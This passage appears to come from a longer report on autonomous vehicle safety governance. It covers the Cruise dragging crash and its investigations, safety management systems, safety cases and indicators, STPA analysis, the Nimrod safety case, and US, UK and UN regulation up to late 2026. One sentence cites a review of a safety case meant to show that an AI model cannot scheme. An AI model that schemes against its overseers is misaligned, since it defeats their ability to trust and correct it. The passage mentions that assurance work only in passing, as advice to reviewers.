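Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It did not assess the safety of the cars or of Cruise's operations. Exponent looked for the technical causes of the crash, but did not review the company's overall safety systems or culture. As a result, neither firm examined the questions an investigator would ask to find the latent conditions: who had approved the pull-over rule, whether anyone had analysed its hazards, and whether Cruise had ever tested it with a dummy under the car.

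Koopman argues that Cruise removed safety drivers too early, gave the car too much freedom after a collision, and had not prepared its staff for a crisis. A driver in the car would almost certainly have prevented the dragging. That does not prove that Cruise removed drivers too early, because the same is true of any driverless service, but Koopman also cites the many earlier times Cruise cars had obstructed emergency workers. His engineering recommendations matter more for prevention, because new leaders and a better legal team might have given NHTSA a complete account but would not have stopped the next car from pulling over after a collision.

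Koopman worked only from the two reports, and he advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith gives reasons to be cautious about Quinn Emanuel's report. The firm's clients included General Motors, yet the report covers none of General Motors' internal discussions. Some witnesses were unavailable after Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Cruise even redacted the number of cameras on the car. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators whose accounts conflicted with Cruise's.

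These limits matter most for the finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same day or shown it to city officials. This is a strong argument against an organised plan to conceal the dragging, but a weaker one against a decision to keep quiet and hope that nobody asked. Two interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one of them remembered the words "we dodged a bullet". On Cruise's statements to the press, Smith thinks it is clear that the company misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Cruise kept using a statement that its leaders knew was incomplete, which supports his view.

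The software engineer Dan Luu offers a less damning explanation, arguing that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel criticised is normal at technology companies and probably more open than at most large ones. He presents this as an opinion, but it fits Cruise's use of severity levels, war rooms and hot fixes, which are common tools for repairing websites. A website team can restore the service first and write up the causes later, but after a vehicle has injured someone, regulators need the facts while they are deciding whether the rest of the fleet is safe to drive.

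### Penalties, departures and closure

The DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's permits. The car's behaviour raised doubts about whether the fleet could respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, and Koopman also thinks the company's communication did more than the crash to end its operations. The communication probably did more to anger the DMV, but full disclosure would not have removed the doubts about the fleet's safety.

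Vogt resigned in November 2023. Cruise also dismissed nine executives and, in December, laid off 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*.

Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered California $75,000 to settle allegations that could have led to a fine of $1.5 million. The CPUC settled for $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Quinn Emanuel had published its report ten months earlier, and Cruise's admission makes the firm's finding on intent harder to accept, at least for the written report to NHTSA.

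The three fines total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the loss of the business. In December 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Bauranov describes the closure as the end of a chain of events that began when Cruise omitted the dragging from its account of the crash. The two explanations are compatible, because Cruise's driverless cars had been off the road for most of the previous year while Waymo expanded.

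## Safety management systems and safety cases

After Cruise's crash, contractors had no reliable way to report what they had seen to the people deciding whether the company's cars should keep driving. A safety management system (SMS), a company's standing procedures for finding and controlling risks, is supposed to provide a way to do this. A company with a working SMS also builds its safety case as part of its ordinary work and updates it when something changes.

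### The parts of an SMS

Shipping, chemical and aviation companies used safety management systems (SMS) long before autonomous vehicle companies did. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart et al., 2024) traces the idea to the 1970s, when industrial technology was becoming too complex for regulators to supervise in detail. The SMS rules of US transport regulators share four components. Safety policy sets objectives and responsibilities, safety risk management finds and controls hazards, safety assurance checks that the controls work, and safety promotion covers training and communication.

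Wichner, who works at Waymo, and his colleagues think these four are too few for a robotaxi company. Airlines must also follow thousands of regulations on training, records, spare parts and other matters, so an airline's SMS can leave those out. A robotaxi company has no comparable rules. Wichner and colleagues therefore compared about 1,700 entries from the tables of contents of safety frameworks in many industries and arranged the results in five elements. The last column of the table pairs each element with a weakness at Uber, Cruise or Waymo.

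| Element | Main contents | Weakness it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture management | Stated expectations, training, surveys, corrections | Uber staff who thought the cars unsafe reportedly could not halt testing |
| Safety planning | Policies, legal duties, records, competence, projects | Uber's ATG had no formal safety plan |
| Safety governance | Committees, concern reporting, audits, contractors, links between departments | Cruise's contractors could not reach the crisis team |
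| Safety risk management | Hazard analysis, emergencies, investigations, changes, workforce involvement | A Waymo software release turned an old rule about not blocking buses into a hazard |
| Safety life cycle management | Engineering, manufacturing, operations, disposal | A remote assistance prompt combined two questions |

Wichner and colleagues point out that the US aviation rule on SMSs never mentions safety culture. They want companies to manage culture like any other process, by setting expectations, measuring progress and correcting problems. Surveys can help, but stated values are weak evidence of culture, since ATG also had a list of core values. A record of which concerns employees raised, and what managers did about each, is harder to fake. The proposal does not specify which elements a company should introduce first or how it would know it had done enough.

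### From a hazard report to a decision

The framework lists the functions that should deal with a reported hazard but does not specify how a report should move between them. The following invented example shows one possible route. A remote agent notices that the school bus prompt asks two questions at once and files a concern. The reporting system assigns it a date and an owner, even if the agent's supervisor considers it trivial. A safety analyst from outside the team that wrote the prompt works out what a wrong answer could lead to, how often cars ask the question, and whether anything else would stop the car. She also asks other agents how they read the prompt, because staff often do a job differently from how managers imagine it.

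If a single wrong answer of "No" could send a car past children, the analyst needs the authority to impose a temporary restriction, such as making cars wait until the bus has left. Engineers propose asking two separate questions. A safety committee decides whether that change is enough and records who accepted the remaining risk. A month later, someone checks whether wrong answers have become less frequent, and the agent learns what happened to her report.

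A report can get lost at any handover. If there are six handovers, and 90% of the reports that should go further get through each one, only 53% reach the end. A company can measure this by tracing a sample of old reports to see where each one stopped.

Wichner and colleagues recommend several layers of committees, with safety experts independent of engineering, product development and operations. They also consider frontline workers' reports a necessary addition to data, because workers notice things that sensors don't record. Workers will report only if they expect fair treatment. Wagner and Gittleman (2026), in *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations*, argue that a bad safety measurement should lead to an investigation rather than a search for someone to blame, although managers should still distinguish honest errors from reckless conduct.

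### Claims, arguments and evidence

Every safety case contains a claim that could turn out to be false, evidence (test results, records or analyses), and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. In a large case, engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, and often draw the result as a tree.

Suppose a company claims that its test operators catch dangerous errors in time. Its evidence is that operators stopped the car in 96 of 100 staged failures on a closed track. The company also needs an argument that the track results apply to the road, where an operator may have gone two hours without incident before a failure. A reviewer who checks only the count of 96 will overlook that argument, which is the weakest part of the case.

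Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case for an autonomous system should, at a minimum, describe the system and its surroundings, establish how much trust people need to place in it, and show that it is trustworthy enough for initial deployment. The case should also show that the system will remain trustworthy as the surroundings change, threats evolve and parts fail. A company that writes its case only once, for the launch, will be able to say little about this last requirement.

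### What the three main standards require

This table is based on *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), which compares the main standards.

| Standard | Source of danger | What the company has to do | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Rate each hazard and reduce its risk to a reasonable level | Harm from a system that works exactly as designed |
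| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | Look for conditions that trigger them, and reduce the unknown dangerous scenarios | Situations that nobody found before deployment |
| UL 4600 | Any source of significant loss | Argue in a safety case that the whole system is acceptably safe, and keep checking the argument | Risks that the company's own definition of "acceptable" allows |

Exponent found no failed part in the Cruise crash, so analyzing malfunctions would have contributed little. ISO 21448 fits better because it would have engineers look for conditions in which the software misjudges a person's position, such as when she is lying against the bumper. Under UL 4600, Cruise would also have had to justify its whole response to a collision, including the role of remote staff.

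ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to add up the risks from different hazards. If a car has 100 hazards and each causes a serious injury once in 100 million miles, each may look acceptable, yet together they cause a serious injury every million miles. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks, but it leaves the company to define "safe" in its own safety case, so a reviewer has to examine the definition as well as the evidence.

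Koopman and Widen also object that older standards rely on a person to keep a machine within its limits, as a pilot does by staying on the ground in a storm. A driverless car has to enforce its own operational design domain, and it needs a safe response when a sudden change in the weather takes it outside that domain. Other documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for learned components, supplement these three. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/TS 5083 provides an overall safety framework for cars at SAE levels 3 and 4.

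### Indicators that test a claim after deployment

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which connect a safety case to what happens on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains that each indicator consists of a measurement, a threshold and a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to respond.

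Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators measure warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because they can miss unsafe behavior. Waymo's crash counts, for example, did not include its school bus violations.

For example, a safety case might assume that remote agents answer at most 1 in 1,000 school bus questions wrongly. The company tests this by mixing recorded scenes into the agents' work, and the agents get four of the first 500 wrong. If the assumption were true, the chance of four or more mistakes would be about 0.2%, so the company can conclude, before any child has been hurt, that the assumption is almost certainly wrong.

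The company then has to find the cause and decide what the cars may do in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues list responses such as lowering speeds, keeping the cars out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. A company with a large fleet has less time to respond, because its cars meet the same danger more often. After a software update, an indicator designed for the old version may not fit the new one.

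A claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, add that a safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, that a leading indicator may predict nothing, and that the response may come too late. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor the first. One would raise an alarm whenever a serious loss occurred and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. Their paper works through the logic but does not test the proposal on a fleet.

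### Analysing one command with STPA

Leveson's method, STPA, helps engineers decide which claims they need. The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Analysts look for these actions by considering each of Leveson's four kinds of control error. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes might not engage on landing, engage during take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release too soon.

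The same questions apply to the command "pull over after a collision". The controller is the driving software. The main hazards are that the car moves while a person is under or against it, stops where other traffic may hit it, or blocks emergency workers.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | After a light scrape on a motorway, with nobody near, the car stays in a fast lane |
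| Given wrongly | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
| Given too early or too late | The car moves before anyone has checked around it, or after passengers have begun to get out |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The car keeps going although something is caught beneath it, or stops halfway and blocks an ambulance |

The Cruise car's behavior fits three of the four rows. It should not have moved with the woman underneath, it set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, and it continued for 20 feet. Each of these errors suggests a different protection: detecting the person, waiting for a check, and stopping when the car meets resistance. The first row shows why banning all movement would also be dangerous.

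Analysts next ask what information the software needs to give the command safely, and what feedback would provide it. The software must determine where the person is, whether the car is already at the edge of the road, and whether the way to the kerb is clear. Cruise's software got the first two wrong. An analyst who asked during design how the car would confirm that nobody was underneath would have struggled to find a dependable answer.

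A remote worker may also be able to move the car, which would give it two controllers. The handbook warns that controllers acting in parallel can make wrong assumptions about what each other will do. Engineers could address this with a rule that any instruction to stay still overrides an instruction to move.

The second row, in which the car pulls over with a person underneath, can be turned into the following entries in a safety case:

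After hitting a person, or an object it can no longer locate, the car must stay still until a remote worker has confirmed that nobody is under or against it.

Claim: the car does not move after a collision while anyone is under or against it.

Indicator: the number of times a car moves after such a collision without a recorded confirmation. The threshold is one.

Track tests with dummies in many positions, including under the car, could provide evidence for the claim. The indicator gives an earlier warning than a count of people dragged. Suppose one collision in 200 leaves a person trapped, and a software fault lets the car skip the confirmation in one collision in 20. The indicator would have an even chance of exposing the fault within 14 collisions. A company that waited for a trapped person would need about 138 collisions for an even chance of seeing one.

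However, the indicator would stay at zero if remote workers gave their confirmation when they could not see under the car. The company must therefore also require a clear view of the area and track a second indicator, the share of recorded test scenes in which workers overlook a person. STPA helps find these gaps, but it does not estimate how likely each one is to cause harm, so engineers still need data to decide which to fix first.

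### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a hazard created by design decisions and modifications that began in the 1960s. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

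In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave restated his findings and called the safety case "paper safety". He said it left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the fatal one, and did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment that burned. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write it, and few of them knew it existed.

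According to passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone. This is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because no harm has yet followed.

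In Reason's terms, the safety case had become a latent condition. It led officials to believe that somebody had examined the aircraft's hazards properly, when without it they would have known that nobody had.

Advocates of safety cases accept much of this. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, told the inquiry that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, because no system is absolutely safe. Kelly has also published a list of traps, including the "apologetic" case, written to explain away a flaw and avoid a redesign, and the lack of people skilled at challenging assumptions. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, write them in-house, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

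They reply, in effect, that the method is sound and the Nimrod team used it badly. The team clearly did, but Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already found similar faults in railway safety cases: too much paperwork, too much reliance on consultants, and audits that checked procedures instead of substance. Since similar faults appeared in both industries, pressures on the people who write safety cases are probably part of the cause, and advice to write better cases will not be enough to remove the faults.

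### How assurance hides weaknesses

One such pressure comes from decisions that have already been made. If managers have announced a launch date, whoever writes the safety case knows which conclusion they expect. Haddon-Cave observed that many military safety cases set out to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to look for reasons it might be unsafe. Companies can counter this by writing down, before testing, which results would stop the launch. They can also have someone argue the opposite of each claim and look for evidence to support it, for example evidence that remote workers cannot see a person under the car. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), on a safety case for an AI model, advises reviewers to find out which decisions the case is meant to support.

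Reviewers may also lack independence. The Nimrod project's independent adviser was the defence technology company QinetiQ. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems misled both QinetiQ and the ministry's project team into thinking the work was complete. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the review also blamed QinetiQ's task manager for failing to provide real independent assurance. Using a separate company is therefore not enough to make a review independent. Reviewers need to see the raw results as well as a presentation, and they need the power to delay approval. Insiders can still write the safety case, as Haddon-Cave wanted, while outsiders challenge it.

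A third weakness is that a safety case can rely on a human operator who is not watching. Suppose the driving software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and the company assumes that the operator catches 99% of them. It will predict one uncorrected error per million miles. If the operator catches only 80%, the actual rate will be one per 50,000 miles, 20 times as high, even if every other number in the safety case is correct.

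ISO 26262 allows this kind of credit, because developers rate a hazard partly by how well a driver could control it. Koopman and Widen describe a driver assistance system that US regulators investigated over collisions with emergency vehicles. There were eventually at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Drivers could use the system on unsuitable roads, and it did not do enough to keep them attentive. UL 4600 avoids part of the problem because the scope of its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), assumes that nobody supervises the driving. A company can bring the problem back by assuming that its remote staff always answer correctly.

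### Whether these methods reduce accidents

The evidence for SMSs consists mostly of accident figures before and after an industry adopted them. Wichner and colleagues collected these:

| Industry | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines worldwide | Accidents, 2015–2023 against 2005–2014 | 44% fewer |
| US aviation | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2021 | 10% fewer |
| US chemical companies | Process safety incidents, 2011–2022 | From 282 to 189 |
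| US public transport | Safety events per 100 million vehicle miles, 2012–2021 | From 389 to 512 |
| US workplaces | Deaths per 100,000 workers, 2011–2022 | From 3.5 to 3.7 |

The airline figure compares nine years with ten, so if these are totals, the fall per year is about 38%. The later period also includes the pandemic, when airlines flew much less. Some airlines had begun to adopt SMSs well before 2015, and aircraft and training improved over the same years. The 10% fall in US accidents per flight hour is more informative because it accounts for the amount of flying.

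Wichner and colleagues credit safety management systems (SMSs) with part of the improvement in aviation and chemicals, but suggest that public transport did badly because agencies faced inconsistent requirements. This may be right, but counting every fall in accidents as a success for SMSs and every rise as poor implementation rules out any evidence against them. A fairer test would compare companies that had to adopt an SMS with similar companies that didn't have to. US regulators began requiring large airlines to have an SMS in 2015 and extended the rule to some aircraft manufacturers and smaller operators only in 2024, so researchers could compare the two groups' accident trends between those years.

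In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing promised to introduce an SMS, but it continued to have serious safety problems. This shows that a promise to adopt an SMS is weak evidence of safety, though it does not prove that SMSs fail. Corinne Bieder, in a history of aviation SMSs quoted by Wichner and colleagues, concludes that they may help to identify large, stable problems but miss changing ones. This is a particular concern for a company that replaces its software every few weeks.

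Sumwalt, the former NTSB chairman, has a different answer to critics who call SMSs a paperwork burden. He says an SMS consists of things a professional operator should be doing anyway. He is right about the most useful parts, such as following up hazard reports, and a company does not need accident statistics to justify these practices. The matched-company research that Reason cited also supports them, since it linked good safety information systems to safer companies.

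There is even less evidence on whether safety cases work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* considers which research methods could settle the question. Leveson has claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Comparing industries is a poor test, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, and regulators are more likely to demand safety cases where the dangers are greatest. Researchers could learn more by planting known hazards in a set of designs and measuring whether reviewers find more of them with a safety case than without one.

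### What driving companies publish

Waymo has published its method in stages. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out its overall approach, which aims to show an absence of unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle et al., 2025) adds guidelines for approving a deployment. In June 2025, Waymo presented twelve readiness criteria to the public and acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to build a safety case (Waymo, 2025). Each criterion guides the decision to deploy and feeds into a broader safety case, according to the statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025).

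Some material reaches the public through regulators and legislators. When Waymo expanded its service area in 2025, it filed a revised passenger safety plan and a map of its permitted operating area with California's utilities commission. In 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance in response to a senator's request.

BMW has taken a more statistical approach. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how the company combined experiments, field data and expert judgement to estimate the remaining risk of its first level 3 system by simulation. BMW aimed for a positive risk balance, meaning the system should cause less harm than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen warn against relying on this test alone, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to find.

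The school bus fault tests Waymo's published process. In its June 2025 statement, Waymo said the criteria helped ensure it had monitoring in place to catch new risks. Through that monitoring, Waymo found a case about a month after releasing the faulty software, so detection worked at least in part. The software fix then took another eight weeks to reach every car, which was slow for a danger to children.

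Outsiders can see from a list of criteria what a company considers before a launch. To judge its conclusions, they would also need the thresholds, the results and any objections from reviewers. The company could publish much of this without revealing how its software works. For example, it could report each year its main safety claims, the indicator for each claim, every time an indicator crossed its threshold, and how long the cars kept driving afterwards before the company restricted or repaired them.

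## Regulators and outside investigators

Waymo can choose how much of its safety case to publish because no federal law requires it to have one. Reason included regulators among the people who create latent failures, and they often do so by omission. If a state never asks a company how it keeps test operators alert, a company with no good answer can start testing anyway. The omission is also a common cause of latent failures across companies, because it removes the same check from every company in the state.

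### Self-certification and prior approval

US carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes these standards as largely self-administered. NHTSA monitors safety data and can seek a recall once there is evidence of an unreasonable risk.

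Self-certification works fairly well for brakes, because a standard specifies how they must perform and anyone can buy the car and test them. No federal standard specifies how well software must drive. A robotaxi company therefore certifies the car's lamps and brakes, but makes no formal declaration about whether the car will stop for a school bus.

Under prior approval, a company must satisfy an authority before its vehicles go on the road. D'Agostino and colleagues note that in the nuclear and maritime industries, independent bodies evaluate safety cases and advise the officials who decide. Prior approval matters for latent conditions because they may cause no crashes for years, which leaves a defect investigator with nothing to react to. An official who has to approve a car can ask what it would do after hitting a pedestrian without waiting for a crash, but only if the official thinks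 of the question.

### What the NTSB asked governments to do

In its 2019 report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving tests, and for not creating one in the 20 months after the crash. It also found that NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received.

A gap in one state's rules can weaken the rules in another. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Bauranov argues that states compete for autonomous vehicle companies, so the weakest rules effectively become the national minimum.

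In letters sent in December 2019, the NTSB (2019) made two recommendations to NHTSA and two to Arizona:

| Recipient | Recommendation | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Self-assessment remains voluntary |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments continually, including how companies monitor operators | No mandatory assessments to evaluate |
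| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | A 2021 law requires a police interaction plan and a written statement for cars without a driver, but no such risk plan |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | The 2021 law does not provide for this |

The NTSB also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to adopt the two measures it had recommended to Arizona. The NTSB could only urge recipients to act and request a reply within 90 days.

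The Arizona measures might have exposed one of ATG's weaknesses. An expert who asked how ATG checked its operators' attention would have learned that it reviewed in-car video, and a request for the records would have shown that ATG could not say how often it did so. But if an application form had not also asked for the records, ATG would probably have given only a reassuring description of its cameras.

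### NHTSA's crash reports

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order applies if an automated driving system or a level 2 driver assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA has amended it three times. The second amendment took effect in May 2023 and, among other changes, set a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*.

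NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days, up from one, to report a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. It no longer requires them to report every minor crash of an automated vehicle. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, they can also leave out a level 2 crash if the only reportable consequence is that the car needed towing.

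NHTSA defended the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, arguing that its staff often did not follow up on a report for several days and that most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. The argument is reasonable about speed, but a direct call gives NHTSA only what the company chooses to tell it. When Cruise called the day after its crash, it did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

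The order is broad in some useful ways. A car counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to a crash between other vehicles, even if it touched neither. Companies must act on information from any source, including news reports, before they have verified it. NHTSA expects reports of about 9,100 crashes a year, enough to reveal patterns that no single police department would see.

An event counts as a crash only if there is an impact. If a car drives past a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone, the company has no crash to report. Companies also don't have to report an employee's warning or a failed simulation.

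The order also does not require companies to look for crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB investigators a month after it happened. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes wherever they have the technical ability to do so.

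Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees this information, but outside researchers may be unable to tell whether a new software version is worse than the last one or whether a car was operating where it should not have been.

The order also does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes after driving 20 million miles, and another reports 10 after driving 1 million. The second company's cars crash five times as often per mile.

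In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order and received 14, most of which were supportive but suggested changes. It left the order unchanged, saying it had balanced the need for information against the burden on companies. That burden is a fair concern when companies must describe thousands of minor crashes in detail, but it is a weak reason not to require mileage, which fleet operators already know.

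### Investigations, permits and inquiries

Each of the other instruments covers some of what the crash reports leave out.

| Instrument | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash order | Patterns among crashes | Near misses, internal warnings, miles driven | Investigation, or a fine for failing to report |
| NHTSA defect investigation | A suspected fault, even without a crash | Faults nobody suspects, and the same fault at other companies | Recall |
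| NHTSA recall query | Whether an earlier fix worked | Hazards unrelated to that recall | New or wider recall |
| California permits | Gaps in an application, and crashes in the state | Objections inside the company | Refusal or suspension |
| NTSB inquiry | The decisions that led to a crash | Companies that have not yet had a serious one | Recommendations |

A defect investigation can reveal much more than a crash report because NHTSA can demand a company's internal records. But something has to prompt the investigation, and in the school bus case it was a news report about one car. Bauranov reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, which leaves fewer people to notice such reports or read the records.

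A recall also covers only one company's defect. Bauranov contrasts this with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can describe an unsafe condition and require all affected operators to show that they have dealt with it. He wants Congress to give NHTSA a similar power over unsafe behaviour by automated vehicles. With that power, NHTSA could have responded to Cruise's crash by giving every robotaxi company a deadline to show what its cars did with a dummy lying underneath. Because the companies' software differs, ordering them all to copy Cruise's fix would have made little sense, but they could all have run the test.

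Internal warnings are the hardest evidence for outsiders to obtain. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses confidentially and without fear of retribution. Bauranov says autonomous vehicle companies have nothing equivalent. US law offers rewards to motor industry employees who report serious safety violations, but only if the government then collects more than $1 million in penalties. A remote agent who notices a badly worded prompt is unlikely to think of herself as that kind of whistleblower.

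California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Suspending a permit can be much faster than a federal recall. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. But its decision depends partly on what the company tells it, and a suspension applies only in California.

An NTSB inquiry is the best of these tools for finding latent conditions, because investigators look at staffing, supervision and design as well as the last few seconds before a crash. An inquiry usually begins only after a crash, takes a year or more, and ends in recommendations that recipients don't have to follow.

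### The rules in late 2026

*America Leads* (2026), a strategy the U.S. Department of Transportation released in September, sets out the federal government's plans. It creates no binding duties, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance on remote operations, software updates and safety management systems.

NHTSA also plans to seek comments on minimum standards for how well automated systems drive. According to an agenda entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website, the agency expects to rely on tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such tests would catch a car that cannot handle basic situations, but engineers can tune software to a test they know in advance.

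Changes to the hardware rules are further along than a standard for driving ability, on which regulators are still gathering comments. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that in autumn 2026, NHTSA formally proposed to stop requiring manual turn signal controls in vehicles that only software can drive. The change is sensible, since these controls are useless without a human driver, and it is much easier to write than a standard for driving ability.

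Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the BUILD America 250 Act, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, a manufacturer would certify its own system with a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a human-driven truck. The case would have to include a hazard analysis and cover specific abilities, such as recognising school buses.

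A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), although its headline suggests the whole House did. The bill had not become law by mid-November. After the midterm elections, Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the standard might not exist until 2029.

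The SELF DRIVE Act covers automated vehicles more broadly. Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that a House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), the draft would replace NHTSA's crash order with a national database and require quarterly mileage reports from commercial services. The mileage reports would fix the lack of exposure data. The draft would also override many state rules, so states could lose the power to refuse permits before any federal body gains it.

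California began rewriting its rules in April 2025 with a proposal to require a safety case in applications for driverless permits, as well as reports of hard braking and stuck vehicles. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Under the federal strategy, a traffic violation may also be evidence of a safety defect, so these notices could alert NHTSA to a problem before anyone is hurt.

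In the UK, a vehicle needs government authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 before it can legally drive itself. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it expected the full system to start in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

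The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving exists in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. One version is for countries that use type approval, where an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, assesses its safety case and checks test results before sale. The other is for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States. A country that votes for this version must consider adopting it but may decline.

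| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Safety case | Outside review before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | In force | Not required | None of the driving software |
| BUILD America 250 Act (trucks) | Bill | Required | Manufacturer certifies itself |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Bill | Required in the draft | No routine submission in the draft |
| California | In force, with a revision proposed in 2025 | Part of the revision | DMV decides on permits |
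| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Full system planned for 2027 | Act leaves the evidence to regulations | Government authorisation |
| UN regulation | Adoption planned for 2026 | Required | Safety case review and SMS audit under type approval |

### The dispute over approval before deployment

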